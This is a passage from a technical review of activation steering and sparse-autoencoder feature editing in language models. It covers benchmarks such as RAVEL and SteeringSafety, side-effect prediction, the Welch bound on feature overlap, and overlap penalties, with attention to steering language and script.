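An isolated edit changes its target and leaves everything else alone, so a test has to score both. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built such a test from facts about cities, verbs, Nobel laureates and other things. To change the continent of Paris, they run Llama-2 7B on a sentence about Tokyo and copy the directions thought to represent "continent" into a sentence about Paris. Then they compute three scores:

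Cause = share of questions about the target where the answer changes as intended (from "Europe" to "Asia")

Iso = share of questions about other attributes where the answer stays the same (people in Paris still speak French)

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

"Language" here means the language people speak in a city, which is part of the content. The test does not cover the language, script or style a text is written in.

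The combined score needs a baseline. The benchmark generally keeps only questions that the model answers correctly, so an edit that does nothing has an Iso of 1 and a Cause of about 0, and scores about 50%. These are results for items that the methods had not seen in training:

| What the edit replaces | Disentangle |
|---|---|
| The whole hidden state | 40.5% |
| Selected SAE features | 48.6% |
| Directions trained to change the target | 56.5% |
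| Directions trained to change the target and keep other attributes fixed | 60.1% |

SAE features did slightly worse than making no edit would have, and even the best method beat that baseline by only about 10 points. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that includes the city questions, also found that trained directions worked best and that SAE features were no better than single neurons.

Researchers still use these questions. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes a version in which half of the test pairs are about the edited attribute, so making no edit should again score about 50%. In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a method based on the region where a hidden state lies scored 86% for continent, but only 64% for language and 59% for country.

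Huang and colleagues also found country and language hard to separate with every trained method they used. The methods may not be at fault, because if Paris were in Japan, its people would probably speak Japanese. It is therefore sensible for a model to change both answers, but the Iso score counts this as an error.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, avoided this problem by generating sentences in which four properties could vary separately: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. Voice and tense make this the closest of these tests to style. For each value of a property, such as "past tense", they found the SAE feature that tracked it best, set it to five times its maximum activation and used probes on the last layer to see what changed. They define

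selectivity = change in the target / sum of the changes in values of other properties

In Gemma 2 2B, average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.67, depending on the type of SAE and how strongly the properties correlated in its training data. At 0.25, the changes in other values add up to four times the change in the target. There are seven to nine of these values, so each changes about half as much as the target. Such strong steering may exaggerate the side effects, but one could not have predicted them by looking at the features beforehand, since most features responded to only one property.

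The features also hardly interacted. When Mueller and colleagues steered two at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. But this doesn't show that either feature can be edited alone. Suppose steering tense raises a sentiment score by 0.5, steering sentiment raises it by 2, and steering both raises it by 2.5. The two features don't interact, but steering tense still changes sentiment.

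### How often does steering one behaviour change others?

*SteeringSafety* makes the same comparison for whole behaviours. It steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to answer harmful requests, to invent fewer facts or to show less bias. For each, it compared five steering methods and used 17 datasets to track the target and the other behaviours. Its entanglement score is

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

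over the datasets that were not the target. If one of ten datasets changes by 30 points and the rest stay put, the score is 9.5, the same as if all ten had changed by 9.5 points. A moderate score can therefore hide one severe side effect.

Most scores outside the target changed, although some of these changes must be noise. Reasoning changed least, with average entanglement below 2%. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and moral and political judgements changed most. The highest averages exceeded 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and were around 5% in the other two models. The largest single drop, in a social behaviour, was 76%.

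Knowing the target behaviour was not enough to predict the side effects. Steering models away from inventing facts made Gemma's answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. Even in the same model, two methods with the same target could push another behaviour in opposite directions.

By default, *SteeringSafety* rejected steering vectors that greatly changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only when a prompt resembled the target kept most of the benefit with fewer side effects, but it worked poorly for bias because prompts about bias looked too much like ordinary ones. *SteeringSafety* did not test language, script or style, but selective steering should be easier for language because it is easy to detect in a model's hidden states. Deng and colleagues reduced damage by steering only where features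 of the original language were active.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to use measurements taken before steering to predict how cleanly an SAE feature would steer. The measurements include how close the feature's direction is to its nearest neighbours, how often the feature is active, which other features are active with it, and how strongly its direction acts on the output layer.

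The reasoning extends the two-dimensional example. If steering adds αd to a hidden state, a feature j in a later layer changes by approximately

Δuⱼ ≈ α(gⱼ · d)

where gⱼ, which plays the part of the reader v or w, is the direction in which that later feature is most sensitive to the hidden state. Crowded directions therefore cause side effects only if later features are sensitive along them.

Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and recorded two outcomes. One was stability, meaning whether the feature pushed the output in the same direction in different contexts. The other was collateral, the number of later SAE features that changed by more than a threshold. A regression on the advance measurements then predicted both for features it had not been fitted on. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual values, leaving out measurements of how strongly the features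 activate. The last column comes from a separate test on new text, and compares features predicted to steer cleanly with features predicted to steer messily:

| Model | Stability | Collateral | Collateral per unit of effect, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.21 / 0.28 |

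The predictions are useful for ranking features but far from exact. Choosing features predicted to have few side effects reduced side effects by about a quarter in Llama and an eighth in GPT-2. The reduction was only 4% in Gemma, and in Pythia it could have been due to chance. Stability improved clearly in GPT-2 and Pythia but not in the two larger models, Llama and Gemma.

No single measurement predicted side effects well in every model. Crowding was the best predictor in GPT-2, while the direct effect on the output layer was the best in Pythia and Llama. In Pythia, geometry alone barely predicted side effects, with a correlation of 0.09. Duan concludes that the procedure carries over to new models but must be fitted to each one. This means steering a few hundred features in each model before predicting the side effects of the rest.

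Collateral also includes the changes an edit is meant to cause. Steering towards Hindi should activate later features for Hindi words, and all of these activations would count as collateral. The experiments used Wikipedia text and a general sample of features, and did not test language, script or style separately. A useful version of the measure for language would count only changes in features for content.

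Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, predict something different: whether steering will affect its target at all. Their best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = |μ|² / (total variance of positive examples + total variance of negative examples)

where μ is the mean difference between the two groups. If μ has length 3 and each group has a total variance of 9, the SNR is 9/18, or 0.5. They computed it on half of each dataset, then measured on the other half how much the model's preference for the intended answer rose as steering got stronger. Over six models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, the correlation was 0.76.

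An edit may still have side effects even when the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is high. In artificial data with a known feature direction, the SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well μ recovered that direction, but its correlation with the largest overlap between features was −0.01. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not measure side effects, and they warn that better-separated groups could come with worse fluency.

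They did not test language or script either, and both would probably have high SNRs. But if genre differed along with language, as in the earlier example of Hindi news and English fiction, the SNR could rise even though the vector isolated language less well.

### The least possible overlap

Instead of choosing better features to steer, researchers can try to make features overlap less. The Welch bound limits how far they can go. For N directions in M dimensions, where N is larger than M,

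largest |cosine| ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

Three lines in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to one another. The best arrangement puts them 60° apart, with cosines of 0.5, as the formula gives.

The bound comes from the average squared cosine between directions. For N directions, the squared cosines over all ordered pairs, including each direction paired with itself, add up to at least N²/M. Subtracting N for the self-pairs and dividing by the N(N − 1) remaining pairs gives the fraction under the root. This is the smallest possible average squared cosine between different directions, and the largest squared cosine must be at least the average.

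The bound applies to the set as a whole, so one feature can still be perpendicular to all the others if the others lie in the remaining dimensions. With 12 features in four dimensions, the largest overlap is at least 0.43. If one feature has a dimension to itself, the other 11 share three dimensions, and the largest overlap among them is at least 0.52.

In a real model, reserving dimensions for some features would barely raise the minimum overlap among the rest. The Gemma 2 2B dictionary that Miller and colleagues used has 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, so the largest overlap between any two directions must be at least 0.0205. Reserving separate dimensions for 100 features would raise that minimum only to 0.0209 for the rest. Nobody knows how many features a model really has, but with these numbers it would have enough room to keep a hundred language and script directions perpendicular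 to everything else.

### Penalizing overlap in the dictionary

Miller and colleagues trained an SAE with a penalty on overlap:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × sum of squared dot products between different features

They then froze the SAE's dictionary, inserted the SAE halfway through Gemma 2 2B so that all information passed through it, and trained the model to work with it.

Their theory compares the model's output after an edit with the output it would give if only the chosen feature had changed. Averaged over features, the expected squared difference between the two sets of probabilities is at most

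½ × |A|² × (d − 1) × m × (Kσ² + δ²)

Here d is the number of features and m is their average squared cosine. K features are active at once, σ² is the variance of their strengths, δ is the size of the edit, and |A| is the most that the output layer can stretch a vector. The possible error grows with the overlap between features and with the square of the edit's size. The Kσ² part is interference that was there before the edit.

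This guarantees little, because the Welch bound keeps (d − 1) × m at or above 27.4 for a dictionary of this size, and random directions would already give about 28.4. The squared difference between two sets of probabilities cannot exceed 2, so the formula allows the worst possible error unless |A| and the edit are small. The theory also leaves out the SAE's rule of keeping only the 20 strongest features, which should remove many small false readings. If the penalty helps, it is probably by separating the few pairs that are much closer than random pairs.

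To test it, Miller and colleagues swapped the features for male first names while the model solved school mathematics problems. The new name appeared in 74.9% of solutions with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy did not change significantly, but this is an easy test of isolation because the person's name does not affect the answer.

A stricter measure is the share of the original solution that reappears, in order, after the swap. It rose only from 76.3% to 77.3%, and the two weaker penalties lowered it to 74.6% and 73.0%. The researchers trained only one SAE per penalty in Gemma, so differences this small could be ordinary variation between training runs. The penalty clearly made the intended change more reliable, but there is only weak evidence that it reduced other changes. The researchers also tested places and animals, but not language, script or style.

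### Adding the missing kind of text

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* changes the training data instead. It defines a feature's entanglement as its largest absolute cosine with any other feature. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, the average entanglement was about 0.8, far above the Welch minimum of 0.43. A feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and adding examples of it reduced its entanglement towards that of the others.

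The researchers then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for toxic posts. They steered each model away from toxicity. The table compares toxicity on one set of prompts with prediction error on ordinary text, where lower is better for both:

| Steering | Clean data: toxicity | Clean data: error | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: error |
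|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 3.23 |

At the same strength, medium and strong steering damaged the model trained with 4chan text more than the clean model. But the 4chan model needed less steering. Weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, with a much smaller error. This advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% made the steered models more toxic again.

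The researchers measured cosines only in the toy model. In Olmo, they found that probes detected toxicity more accurately, which could happen without any change in the angle between toxicity and other features. These results therefore do not establish that toxicity became less entangled in Olmo.

They tested only toxicity, but a similar method could test script. Researchers could train matched models on different amounts of romanized Hindi, then steer each one from Devanagari to Latin letters and count the words that change. If script and language are entangled because romanized Hindi is rare, the models that saw more of it should change fewer words.

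### Should related concepts be perpendicular?

An overlap penalty applies the same formula to every pair of features, but some overlap reflects a real relationship, as the work on scales such as kind–cruel suggests. Because the penalty squares each pair's cosine, it acts most on the closest pairs, which are the most likely to be related in meaning. One pair with a cosine of 0.6 adds as much to the penalty as 900 pairs with a cosine of 0.02.

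Miller and colleagues found no loss of accuracy in mathematics. People could presumably still understand the features, since a language model matched descriptions of them to example texts about equally well at every penalty. Neither test would show whether the model had become worse at inferring one property from a related one. Later layers might still connect the two concepts, whatever the angle between their directions. Mueller and colleagues raise a similar doubt, that making features perpendicular may not recover mechanisms that work independently.

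A narrower penalty would avoid much of the problem. Shen and colleagues, for example, made only style and truth directions perpendicular. For language, developers could penalize the overlap between "Hindi" and "rain", which should not affect each other, and leave the overlap between "Hindi" and "Delhi" alone.
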